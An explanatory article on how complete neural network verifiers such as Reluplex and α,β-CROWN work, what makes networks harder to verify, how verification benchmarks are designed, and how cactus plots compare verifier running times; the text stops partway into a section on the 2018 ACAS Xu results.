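# How neural network verifiers scale, and how their running times are compared

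## What does a neural network verifier do, and why can it take so long?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a neural network meets a stated requirement for every input in a region or to find an input there that violates it. Testing cannot supply such a proof, because the region normally contains infinitely many inputs and tests cover only some of them. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that the 1.5 million simulated encounters run in earlier certification work cannot rule out a faulty advisory somewhere in the continuous range of inputs.

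### The terms, and the search as a set of constraints

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The relevant activation function here is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is "on") and turns a negative one into zero (the neuron is "off"). If the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, which is easy to analyze. Verification is difficult because the states change from one input to another.

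A property is a requirement on the network's outputs for every input in a stated region. For instance, one of the ACAS Xu properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold whenever the intruder is far away and much slower. A counterexample is an input in the region for which the property fails. Solvers search for a counterexample, so they print SAT if one exists, meaning the property is violated, and UNSAT if none exists, meaning the property holds. An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A run that reaches the time limit without an answer is a timeout.

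A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it is violated. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time and memory. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always gives up is sound. Usage varies a little. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses "unsound" for methods that can only show some false properties to be false.

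Most complete methods start by writing down what a counterexample would have to satisfy. The first step is to rearrange the property so that it requires a single output to be positive; "y > −5" becomes "y + 5 > 0", and requirements joined by "and" or "or" can go into extra layers at the end of the network. With x₀ for the input, zᵢ for the weighted sums in layer i and xᵢ for the values after the ReLUs, a counterexample is any solution of

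- l ≤ x₀ ≤ u (the input lies in the region),
- zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ for every layer (the weighted sums),
- xᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0) for every hidden layer (the ReLUs),
- zₙ ≤ 0 (the output breaks the property).

Without the ReLU line, this would be a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even with many variables. Equivalently, the verifier can look for the smallest value the output can take. If this minimum is positive, the property holds. The margin is the distance between this worst-case output and zero, the value at which the property would fail.

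### A network with two inputs

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−2, 2]. The two hidden neurons are a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y > −5.

If s = x₁ + x₂, then whichever sign s has, one neuron is off and the other equals |s|, so y = −|s|. The lowest value of y is −4, at the inputs (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds with a margin of 1. A verifier has to prove the property without this shortcut, and it can try several methods.

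Interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. Since s lies in [−4, 4], a and b each lie in [0, 4], so y ≥ −8. This bound is correct but doesn't help here, because −8 is below −5. Interval arithmetic does not track how a and b are related, so it allows a = 4 and b = 4 together, although a = 4 requires s = 4 and b = 4 requires s = −4.

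Splitting the region at s = 0 restores the connection between a and b. Where s ≥ 0, b is zero and a is at most 4, so y ≥ −4. Where s ≤ 0, a is zero and b is at most 4, so again y ≥ −4. The two halves cover the whole region and y stays above −5 in both, so the property holds.

A tighter relaxation reaches the same bound with no split. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of the network and some false ones, so any limit that it proves also applies to the real network. The standard one for ReLUs deals with unstable neurons, those whose input z can be negative or positive within the region as far as the computed bounds l < 0 < u show. It replaces h = max(z, 0) by three linear conditions:

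h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z these enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line of the ReLU. In the example l = −4 and u = 4, so a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −4. (In their 2020 run of the example, Bunel and colleagues print −3 and 5 as the refined bounds on y. A lower bound of −3 cannot be right when the input (2, 2) gives −4; the figures match the interval bounds on y + 5.)

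The triangle is exact here, but usually it is not. For example, with the same s, the function g = max(s, 0) − max(s − 2, 0) has a true maximum of 2. The triangle allows g = 3 at s = 2, so it cannot prove that g stays below 2.5. One split on the sign of s lowers the bound to 2. Bound tightness is how close a relaxation's limits come to the true range. The gap between them tends to widen as errors pass through more layers.

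### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers combine bounding and splitting in a loop called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open parts, which starts with only the original problem, and repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a part from the list.
2. Split it in two, either by halving the range of one input or by taking an unstable neuron and treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.
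3. Bound the output on each new part from below, using a relaxation, and run the network on a few inputs there in case one is a counterexample.
4. Discard every part whose lower bound is above zero, since it cannot contain a counterexample. The other parts go back on the list.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, it stops and returns "violated". If the list becomes empty, the property holds. When the verifier splits on neurons, the loop must finish, because a part with every neuron fixed is an ordinary linear program and its bound is exact. But with k unstable neurons, there may be 2ᵏ such parts.

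Total time is the number of parts multiplied by the average time spent on each. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but let the verifier discard parts sooner. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues measured 0.0015 seconds per part for a tool called Planet, 0.30 seconds for Reluplex and 1.81 seconds for their own best method, which recomputes all its bounds for every part and estimates in advance which input is worth splitting. Their method was the slowest of the three per part but the fastest overall. On the full set of 188 properties, it solved 98.40% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours. Choosing the split well reduced the number of parts by about a factor of ten compared with halving the longest side of the region. The times per part don't compare the algorithms alone, because Planet and Reluplex used a different linear programming package that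 may have been slower, but the difference in software is unlikely to fully explain a gap of three orders of magnitude.

### Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer programming

Bunel and colleagues showed that the three best-known complete methods of 2017, which came from different research communities and look different, are all forms of the search just described.

Mixed-integer programming encodes the problem most directly. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Setting δ = 0 forces the neuron off, and δ = 1 forces h = z. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then branches on the δ variables. To get a bound, it lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which restricts z and h to exactly the triangle.

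Planet, by Ruediger Ehlers, assigns neurons on/off states one at a time. After each assignment, it checks whether the triangle constraints still allow a solution, and backtracks if they don't. It builds its approximation of the network once, at the start. Bunel and colleagues rebuilt their approximation for every part, and attribute much of their speed-up over Planet to the rebuilding.

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs, and puts off choosing between the two cases of each ReLU. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that an existing logic solver, given each ReLU as an either/or choice, may work through every combination and call simplex for each. Reluplex instead keeps a tentative value for every variable, lets some ReLUs be temporarily wrong, and repairs them one by one. In the two-input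 example, it starts with everything at zero, then sets a = 1 and b = 4 to reach y = −5. Now b doesn't match its input, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises that input to 4. This forces x₁ = x₂ = −2, and now a is wrong. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex's relaxation is looser than the triangle because it uses a flat upper bound, h ≤ u, instead of the sloping one. On the example, it gives only y ≥ −8. Reluplex compensates by tightening bounds as it runs. If y ≤ −5, then a + b ≥ 5. Since b is at most 4, a is at least 1, so the first neuron is on and s ≥ 1. The same reasoning applied to b gives s ≤ −1. These two bounds on s contradict each other, which proves the property without any split.

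A small trial by Katz and colleagues shows how much a solver's speed depends on avoiding or managing case splits. They gave six solvers eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, only the five that timed out needed case splits. Two of the four logic solvers answered none of the questions.

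### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers (here, that a counterexample exists) have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Their argument encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of the form "p or q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r) equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and it needs a single ReLU. The network adds up these values for all n clauses, so its output is n when every clause is satisfied. A verifier that determines whether the output can reach n therefore also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

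Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the published proof, though they saw no reason to doubt the claim itself. One gap was that a counterexample might need numbers too long to write down. Their repair uses the on/off pattern as the certificate, which one linear program can check. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

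Unless P = NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every instance. This result concerns the worst case over all networks, including networks built to encode logic puzzles, which are not the ones people train. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little random noise would destroy. It constructs networks whose margin grows in proportion to the number of clauses in the encoded puzzle, so that small noise on every weight almost never changes the answer. Under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every such noisy network. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so these results leave their difficulty to be measured.

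### How much of the search actually happens

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so its 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. Inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of these. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give an upper limit on the number of linear regions, the pieces of input space on which the network is linear. The limit grows as the number of neurons per layer raised to the power of hidden layers times inputs. For ACAS Xu that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that, if a common conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT holds, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than going through the regions one by one.

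Real networks seem to have far fewer regions than even this. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that a randomly initialised network has, on average, at most as many patterns as its number of neurons raised to the power of its number of inputs. Their experiments found that this bound also describes networks during training. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the bound is about 2 × 10¹², though this is only a rough guide to any particular network.

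A verifier visits even fewer regions, because one good bound can settle many of them at once. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds often settled all the others. Reluplex proved the property about a distant, slow intruder on 41 networks with 1,522,384 splits, or about 37,000 per network, and the maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47. This took 394,517 seconds, or about 2.7 hours per network, and four more networks timed out. All of these networks have 300 ReLUs, yet Reluplex took only about five minutes per network to prove another property on 42 of them, which forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and needed 50 hours for a third property on a single network.

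## Why do depth, width and training make some networks harder to verify?

The ACAS Xu networks are all the same size and differ only in their weights, which come from training. Reluplex timed out on some of them and not on others, so size cannot explain the difference. Depth and width still matter in general, because they affect how loose the bounds become and how long each bound takes to compute, but how much they matter also depends on the weights.

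### Error that doubles every two layers

The effect of depth is easiest to see in interval arithmetic. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, interval arithmetic multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. The width of the result (upper limit minus lower limit) is therefore the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so two terms can never cancel.

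One example is a network with two neurons per layer, in which every layer computes the sum and the difference of the previous layer's two values. Each layer's weight matrix is [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Each neuron also adds a constant large enough to keep its ReLU's input positive, so every ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The constants shift the intervals but don't affect their widths, so the calculation can leave the constants out.

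If x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], the first layer's outputs p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂ have exact ranges [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The second layer computes p + q and p − q. Interval arithmetic bounds p + q by [−1, 3], but p + q equals 2x₁, which ranges only over [0, 2]. The value 3 would require p = 2 and q = 1 at the same input, which is impossible because p = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and q = 1 requires x₂ = 0.

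Two layers together simply double both inputs. The true widths therefore double every two layers, while the computed widths double at every layer.

| Layers | Computed width | True width | Computed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

After six layers the bounds are 8 times too wide. Wider layers can make this worse. If every layer uses a 4 × 4 matrix of ones and minus ones whose square is four times the identity, the bounds after six layers are 64 times too wide. Trained weights rarely cancel this neatly, and a network whose weights are all positive produces no such error at any depth.

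Since every ReLU in the example is on, the network is linear and the error comes only from ignoring how p and q are related. The verifier ReluVal, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, avoids this error by replacing the numerical limits with linear expressions in the network's inputs, so the second layer holds (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to 2x₁. A linear program that includes the equations of every layer gives the same exact answer, as does linear bound propagation, the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). With any of these methods, the bounds would still be exact, apart from rounding, if the network above had a hundred layers.

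### The error that remains at unstable neurons

No single linear expression describes an unstable neuron, so even these better methods lose accuracy there. For a neuron whose input z has bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation lies furthest above the true ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l). For bounds of −4 and 4, the gap is 2. The verifier computes l and u from the preceding layers, so loose bounds in early layers produce larger triangles in later ones.

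Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose the constant in the sixth layer above puts one neuron's input in the range [1, 9], so the neuron is always on. Interval arithmetic gives the input a range with the same midpoint but eight times the width, [−27, 37]. If the verifier builds a triangle from those bounds, the gap is about 15.6 instead of zero.

The triangle relaxation can cause the same problem by itself. Let t range over [−4, 4], and let a = max(t, 0) and b = max(−t, 0), so a − b = t. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has input a − b − t + 1, with an always-on neuron carrying t forward. This input is always 1. But at t = 0 the two triangles allow a = 2 with b = 0, or a = 0 with b = 2, so the computed range is [−1, 3]. The verifier therefore has to treat this neuron as unstable too and give it its own triangle, which adds more error to the layers after it.

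Bunel and colleagues built a data set, TwinStream, around this weakness. Each of its networks contains two identical copies of a small random network that receive the same input. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The true output is always that constant, so any gap between the computed lower and upper bounds is error. The set has 81 problems, one for each combination of three input sizes, three depths, three widths and three margins. A mixed-integer program performed best on them, and the methods that split the input region performed worst. Among the methods that split neurons, the one with the tightest bounds also did badly because it took too long to process each part. A compromise that recomputed only one layer's bounds with linear programs did better than both the tightest method and one that computed looser bounds more quickly.

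Splitting on the sign of t would again remove the error, but some verifiers can reduce it first. α,β-CROWN tightens its linear bounds by gradient ascent. It also uses cutting planes, extra constraints that can link several neurons and so exclude combinations of values that separate triangles would allow. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) notes that an earlier method took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver and was effective only on small networks. The paper's method instead infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

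Larger networks also make each bound slower to compute. Bunel and colleagues tested two convolutional networks for handwritten digits with the same sequence of layers, one with 4,804 ReLUs and one with 1,226. Each linear program took more than 2 seconds on the larger network and 0.17 seconds on the smaller, so with about four times as many ReLUs, each program took more than eleven times as long.

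### The PCAMNIST experiment

Because of these mechanisms, deeper and wider networks should usually take longer to verify, but how much longer has to be measured. Bunel and colleagues designed the PCAMNIST data set to do this. Its networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images, as odd or even. Instead of the raw image, each network receives the first k components from a principal component analysis, which summarises images by the directions in which they vary most. Changing k changes the number of inputs.

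The property concerns whether any input can make the score for "odd" exceed the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. Changing this amount sets the margin and can make the property true or false. The base problem has 10 inputs, 4 layers of 25 neurons and a margin of +1000. Bunel and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. They report 27 problems, but the values they list make only 26 distinct ones.

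| Factor | Values | New network for each value? | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5, 10, 25, 100, 500, 784 | Yes | More inputs make the problem harder |
| Neurons per layer | 10, 15, 25, 50, 100 | Yes | Wider networks take longer |
| Layers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | None |
| Margin | ±1, ±10, ±50, ±100, ±1000, ±10,000 | No | Small margins of either sign are much harder |

Each verifier had two hours per problem on a single processor core. In the earlier conference paper, Bunel and colleagues report that no method solved more than half of the problems. They attribute the result for width to the larger number of ReLUs. The result for margin is also consistent with how branch and bound works. If the margin is large and positive, even a loose bound can show that a part contains no counterexample. If it is large and negative, the output falls well below zero somewhere, so a counterexample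 is probably easier to find.

PCAMNIST varies depth as well as inputs, width and margin, but Bunel and colleagues draw no conclusion about depth in either version of the paper. The 2020 journal version plots a curve for depth but discusses only the other three factors. Citing PCAMNIST as showing that deeper networks are harder to verify therefore goes beyond what the paper concludes.

Running times followed similar trends for almost all methods. In the conference paper, Bunel and colleagues take this as a sign that hard problems are hard in themselves and not just for a particular solver. But most of the methods used the same triangle relaxation and would have trouble with the same neurons, which weakens this evidence. In the journal version, they add that the mixed-integer method behaved inconsistently, perhaps because Gurobi changes its strategy with problem size. They also warn against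 generalising from such a small set.

### What varies along with depth

PCAMNIST's margin series isolates its factor better than the other three series do, because all twelve of its problems use the same network and only the threshold changes. In the other series, each value of the factor has its own trained network, so the weights change along with the factor.

The depth comparison uses six networks, one for each number of layers from two to seven. Their test accuracies, in that order, are 95.71%, 96.05%, 96.09%, 95.90%, 95.20% and 96.07%. Having similar accuracies helps the comparison, but it doesn't imply similar weights, and the weights determine how loose the bounds are and which neurons are unstable. If the six-layer network took longer to verify than the five-layer one, the cause might be the extra layer or the particular training run. To tell these apart, one would need to train several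 networks at each depth from different random starting weights and compare the spread within a depth to the differences between depths.

The number of neurons and the relative size of the margin also change with depth. Going from two layers of 25 neurons to seven raises the number of ReLUs from 50 to 175, so we cannot use this series to separate the effect of more layers from the effect of more neurons. The margin of 1000 is in units of the network's output, so it is not equally loose for every network. If we multiplied the weights and the constant of the last layer by ten, every classification would stay the same, but a margin of 1000 would be ten times smaller relative to the output's range.

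The series that varies the number of inputs has a further problem, because its networks also differ in how well they learned the task. Test accuracy rises from 87.3% with 5 inputs to 98.84% with 500.

### Two ways to control the comparison

The tool GDVB generates benchmarks by systematically varying the factors of a given network. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, used it to turn one MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons into 38 networks and 90 verification problems. With this many variants, several networks share each value of a factor, so an analyst can average over them, and one unusual training run matters less than it does in PCAMNIST. But each variant needs its own training, so GDVB reduces the influence of the training run without removing it.

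ReluSplitter, described by Li and Nguyen (2025) in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, involves no training. It rewrites an existing network so that some stable neurons become unstable, while the output stays the same for every input. The property is also unchanged, so the correct answer and the margin stay the same.

A simple identity shows how such a rewrite can work. Take the neuron whose input z ranges over [1, 9]. It is always on, so it just passes z to the next layer. We can replace it using

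z = 5 + max(z − 5, 0) − max(5 − z, 0),

which is true for every z. The next layer absorbs the 5 into its constants and the minus sign into its weights. With t = z − 5, the two new neurons are exactly a and b from the earlier example, and both are unstable. When z is 5, the triangle relaxation now allows the next layer to receive anything from 3 to 7.

Li and Nguyen report that their rewriting makes existing benchmarks significantly harder for state-of-the-art verifiers. Because the network's function doesn't change, this is better evidence about the cause of difficulty than a comparison of separately trained networks. Two networks can behave identically and still differ in how hard they are to verify. The control is imperfect because the rewriting also makes the network slightly larger, as when one neuron became two in the identity above. A verifier might be made to recognise such pairs and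 merge them again, and the extra difficulty would then be weak evidence about ordinary networks. ReluSplitter doesn't measure how much harder a typical seven-layer network is to verify than a typical two-layer one.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) already describes a benchmark made with the tool for the yearly competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 edition has 104 networks and 120 instances. The starting networks come from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, and include both fully connected and convolutional networks. Each rewritten instance has three times the time limit of its original, which partly offsets the extra difficulty, so a simple count of solved instances would understate the effect of the rewriting.

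Rewriting an instance also leaves its correct answer unknown if no verifier has settled the original. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) therefore builds new instances whose answers are known from a mathematical proof. Its generator, VeriStress-GT, has separate settings for different sources of difficulty, which would allow more specific tests than adding unstable neurons alone.

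### Why the number of unstable neurons matters more than size

*Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a verifier does not need to branch on a neuron it has found to be stable, so stable neurons add nothing to the search. A small network can therefore have a far larger worst case than a big one. For example, a network with 1,750 ReLUs, only 20 of them unstable, has at most 2²⁰ on/off patterns (about a million), while a network with 300 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

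Unstable neurons also determine how loose the first bound is. Bunel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the output with a fast formula by Wong and Kolter, in which each unstable neuron lowers the bound by its gap, u|l|/(u − l), multiplied by a number that reflects how strongly the neuron can push the output down. Stable neurons contribute no such term. One of their splitting rules uses the same quantity, in part, to choose the next neuron to split.

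The number of unstable neurons depends on the region as well as the network. For image classifiers, the region usually contains all images whose pixels differ from a given image by at most some ε. A larger ε widens every interval, so more neurons can change sign. Bunel and colleagues varied ε on fixed networks and concluded that difficulty depends on both ε and network size. Because their network with 4,804 ReLUs was more robust than the one with 1,226, they tested it at larger values of ε (0.14 to 0.175, compared with 0.11 to 0.14), so ranking the two by size alone would ignore the difference in ε.

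The number of unstable neurons can also fall during the search. Duong and colleagues give an example with four hidden neurons that all look unstable at first. One of them has an input range of [−0.16, 0.9]. A linear program tightens this to [0, 0.9], which makes the neuron stable and reduces the number of possible on/off patterns from 16 to 8. The verifier then splits on another neuron and immediately settles the "off" case, with a lower bound of 0.0001.

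Their verifier, VeriStable, looks for newly stable neurons throughout the search, since a neuron that is unstable over the whole region may be stable within one part of it. It also explores several parts in parallel and sometimes restarts the search using what it has learned so far. Duong and colleagues found that each of these changes improved on NeuralSAT, the verifier they started from, and that all of them together solved 12 times as many problems. That figure doesn't measure how much stability contributes alone.

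The number of unstable neurons is still only a rough predictor. A neuron with bounds of −1 and 37 has a gap of about 1, while one with bounds of −27 and 37 has a gap of nearly 16, yet each adds one to the count. The count also depends on the bounding method, as the four-neuron example shows, and it doesn't reflect the margin. The twelve problems in PCAMNIST's margin series have the same network and region, and so the same number of unstable neurons at the start of the search, but they ranged from easy to very hard.

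### How training changes the number

Ordinary training rewards correct answers on individual examples and doesn't favour stable neurons. Duong and colleagues cite earlier work by Xiao and others that adds stability to the training objective. They also cite methods that find stable neurons in a finished network and replace their ReLUs with linear functions. They object that none of this work verifies the original network. The objection matters a good deal if someone wants a guarantee about a network they have already deployed, but much less if the developer trains for stability from the beginning and deploys the result, because the verifier then checks the network in use.

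A related approach, interval bound propagation, computes interval bounds over a small region around each training example and penalises the network if the worst output within those bounds would be wrong. Layers like [[1, 1], [1, −1]] tend to be penalised heavily because their computed interval widths grow much faster than their true widths. Training therefore generally favours weights for which interval arithmetic is reasonably accurate. It may also make more neurons stable, since narrower intervals are less likely to contain zero.

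The competition's benchmark for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes, suggests that this can work on much larger networks. Its two networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and were trained using bounds from CROWN, the basic form of the propagation method in α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed all the images that plain CROWN could verify, to make the benchmark harder. Results on the remaining images would therefore underestimate how often networks trained this way can be verified.

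The competition's CORA benchmark is better designed for comparing training methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses a single architecture, seven layers of 250 ReLUs, and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The team behind the verifier CORA produced nine networks by training this architecture on each dataset in three ways, using standard training on individual points, interval bound propagation, and set-based training, which works with whole sets of inputs. Within each dataset, the three networks have the same depth, width and number of inputs, so none of these can explain a difference in how many instances a verifier solves.

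The benchmark has 180 instances and a total time budget of 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds per instance. The CORA team chose short limits to encourage fast verification. The 180 instances use 60 specifications, which would fit a design that tests the same images on all three training methods.

The competition's benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers built on the attention mechanism) lacks this control. Only one of its two networks was trained with a small interval-bound term in the objective, but that network also has three layers instead of two and divides images into smaller patches. If a verifier did better on one of the networks, it would be impossible to tell whether training was the reason.

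CORA shares a weakness with PCAMNIST in that it has only one network for each combination of dataset and training method. The three datasets provide some repetition, so if one training method made verification easiest on all of them, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. The benchmark alone also can't show why a training method helps. Robust training can increase both the margin and the number of stable neurons, and PCAMNIST suggests that a larger margin would make verification easier even with the same stable neurons. Measuring both for each of the 180 instances would help separate the two explanations.

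## How does a curve of problems solved against time compare two verifiers?

When a verifier runs on a benchmark of 180 instances, some runs time out and have no running time to record, so an average summarizes the results poorly. Dolan and Moré (2002) point out in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that a few very hard problems can dominate an average. Leaving out every problem on which some solver failed biases the comparison against the solvers that fail least. Assigning a penalty time to each failure avoids this bias, but the result then depends on the penalty. Researchers therefore often compare verifiers using a cactus plot, a curve that shows how many instances a verifier solves within each time limit.

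### How to draw the curve

Suppose a benchmark has N instances and a verifier takes time tᵢ on instance i. The height of its curve at time t is

F(t) = (number of instances answered correctly with tᵢ ≤ t) / N.

Timeouts and wrong answers don't add to the count of solved instances, but they are still included in N. The curve starts at zero, goes up by 1/N for each solved instance, and stays flat after the last one. It reaches 1 only if the verifier answers every instance correctly.

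A cactus plot is the empirical distribution function of the running times, with an infinite time for every unsolved instance. For observations x₁, …, xₙ, this function gives the share that are at most t. The SAT Museum, a website that compares old and new programs for solving logical formulas, calls its graph of 300 benchmarks a "CDF plot", short for cumulative distribution function.

There are two conventions for the axes. *SAT Competition All Time Winners on SAT Competition 2011 Benchmarks* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) puts time on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 5,000 seconds, and the number of solved instances on the vertical axis, so a higher curve is better. It plots 24 curves, for solvers dated from 1992 to 2022. CRIL, a research laboratory at the University of Artois in France, puts the number of solved instances on the horizontal axis and the resource used, in this case memory,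 on the vertical axis, so a lower curve is better. Swapping the axes turns F into its inverse. If the resource is time, the height of the curve at k is the verifier's k-th shortest time. This is also the smallest time limit under which it would have solved k instances, provided that it behaves the same way under a shorter limit.

The time axis is often logarithmic, because running times can range from fractions of a second to hours. The first minute takes up less than 1% of a linear axis covering two hours, but 46% of a logarithmic axis from one second to two hours. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so a processor that halves every running time moves every point on the curve left by the same distance.

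### Two tools and six instances

Suppose two tools run on the same six instances with a limit of 100 seconds. Tool A solves five in 1, 2, 3, 50 and 90 seconds and times out on the sixth. Tool B solves five in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 25 seconds and also times out on one. All the answers are correct. The table lists F(t) at each time when either curve rises, and at the limit.

| t (seconds) | F(t) for A | F(t) for B | Ahead |
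|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 2/6 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 3/6 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 3/6 | 1/6 | A |
| 12 | 3/6 | 2/6 | A |
| 15 | 3/6 | 3/6 | Equal |
| 20 | 3/6 | 4/6 | B |
| 25 | 3/6 | 5/6 | B |
| 50 | 4/6 | 5/6 | B |
| 90 | 5/6 | 5/6 | Equal |
| 100 | 5/6 | 5/6 | Equal |

The curves meet at 15 seconds, and at 20 seconds B has solved more problems. They meet again at 90 seconds and stay equal up to the time limit.

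Reading the plot vertically, at a fixed time, shows which tool solves more instances within that budget. With 10 seconds per instance, A solves three and B solves one. With 60 seconds, B solves five and A solves four. At the full 100 seconds they are tied, so someone who looked only at the final counts would see no difference between them. (How much the choice of limit matters in practice is a question for a later section.)

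Reading the plot horizontally shows how long each tool needs to solve a given share of the instances. A solves half of them in 3 seconds and B in 15. To solve five sixths, A needs 90 seconds and B needs 25. The plot therefore doesn't show that either tool is faster overall. A suits a user who wants quick answers to the easy instances, and B suits one who wants as many answers as possible within half a minute.

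If the time axis is linear, the area between the curve and the line F = 1, up to the time limit, is the average time per instance with each timeout counted as 100 seconds. This is 41 seconds for A and about 30 for B. The average over solved instances alone is less useful because a verifier can lower it by stopping early. For A it is 29.2 seconds, but it would have been 2 seconds if A had stopped after 3 seconds on every instance.

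The choice of time axis can change a reader's impression of the same data. On a linear axis from 0 to 100 seconds, A is ahead over 14% of the width and B over 70%. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100 seconds, A is ahead over 59% and B over 33%, so A looks much better, although both plots are correct.

### Running totals

Some plots that look like cactus plots show accumulated time instead. Brain, Davenport and Griggio (2017), in *Benchmarking Solvers, SAT-style*, sort each solver's times from shortest to longest, discard the timeouts, and plot the points (t₁, 1), (t₁ + t₂, 2), (t₁ + t₂ + t₃, 3) and so on. For the two tools above, this gives:

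| Instances solved | A, own time | B, own time | A, running total | B, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 22 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 37 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 56 | 57 |
| 5 | 90 | 25 | 146 | 82 |

At four instances, the plot of time limits favours B, which solves four with a limit of 20 seconds per instance where A needs 50. The plot of running totals favours A, whose four shortest runs take 56 seconds altogether, against 57 for B. The running total is the time a tool needs to solve its k easiest instances one after another. It is optimistic for planning, because nobody knows in advance which instances those will be, and it leaves out the 100 seconds each tool spent on its timeout.

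A curve that continues past the time limit for a single run must show running totals, even if the axis label is unclear. Here, A's curve ends at 146 seconds, although no run lasted longer than 100 seconds.

### The ACAS Xu curves of 2018

Bunel and colleagues plotted such curves for the 188 ACAS Xu properties, using the time taken on each property. As with PCAMNIST, every verifier had two hours per property, one processor core and 20 GB of memory. A violated property counted as solved only if the verifier produced a valid counterexample. The results describe the tools of 2018.

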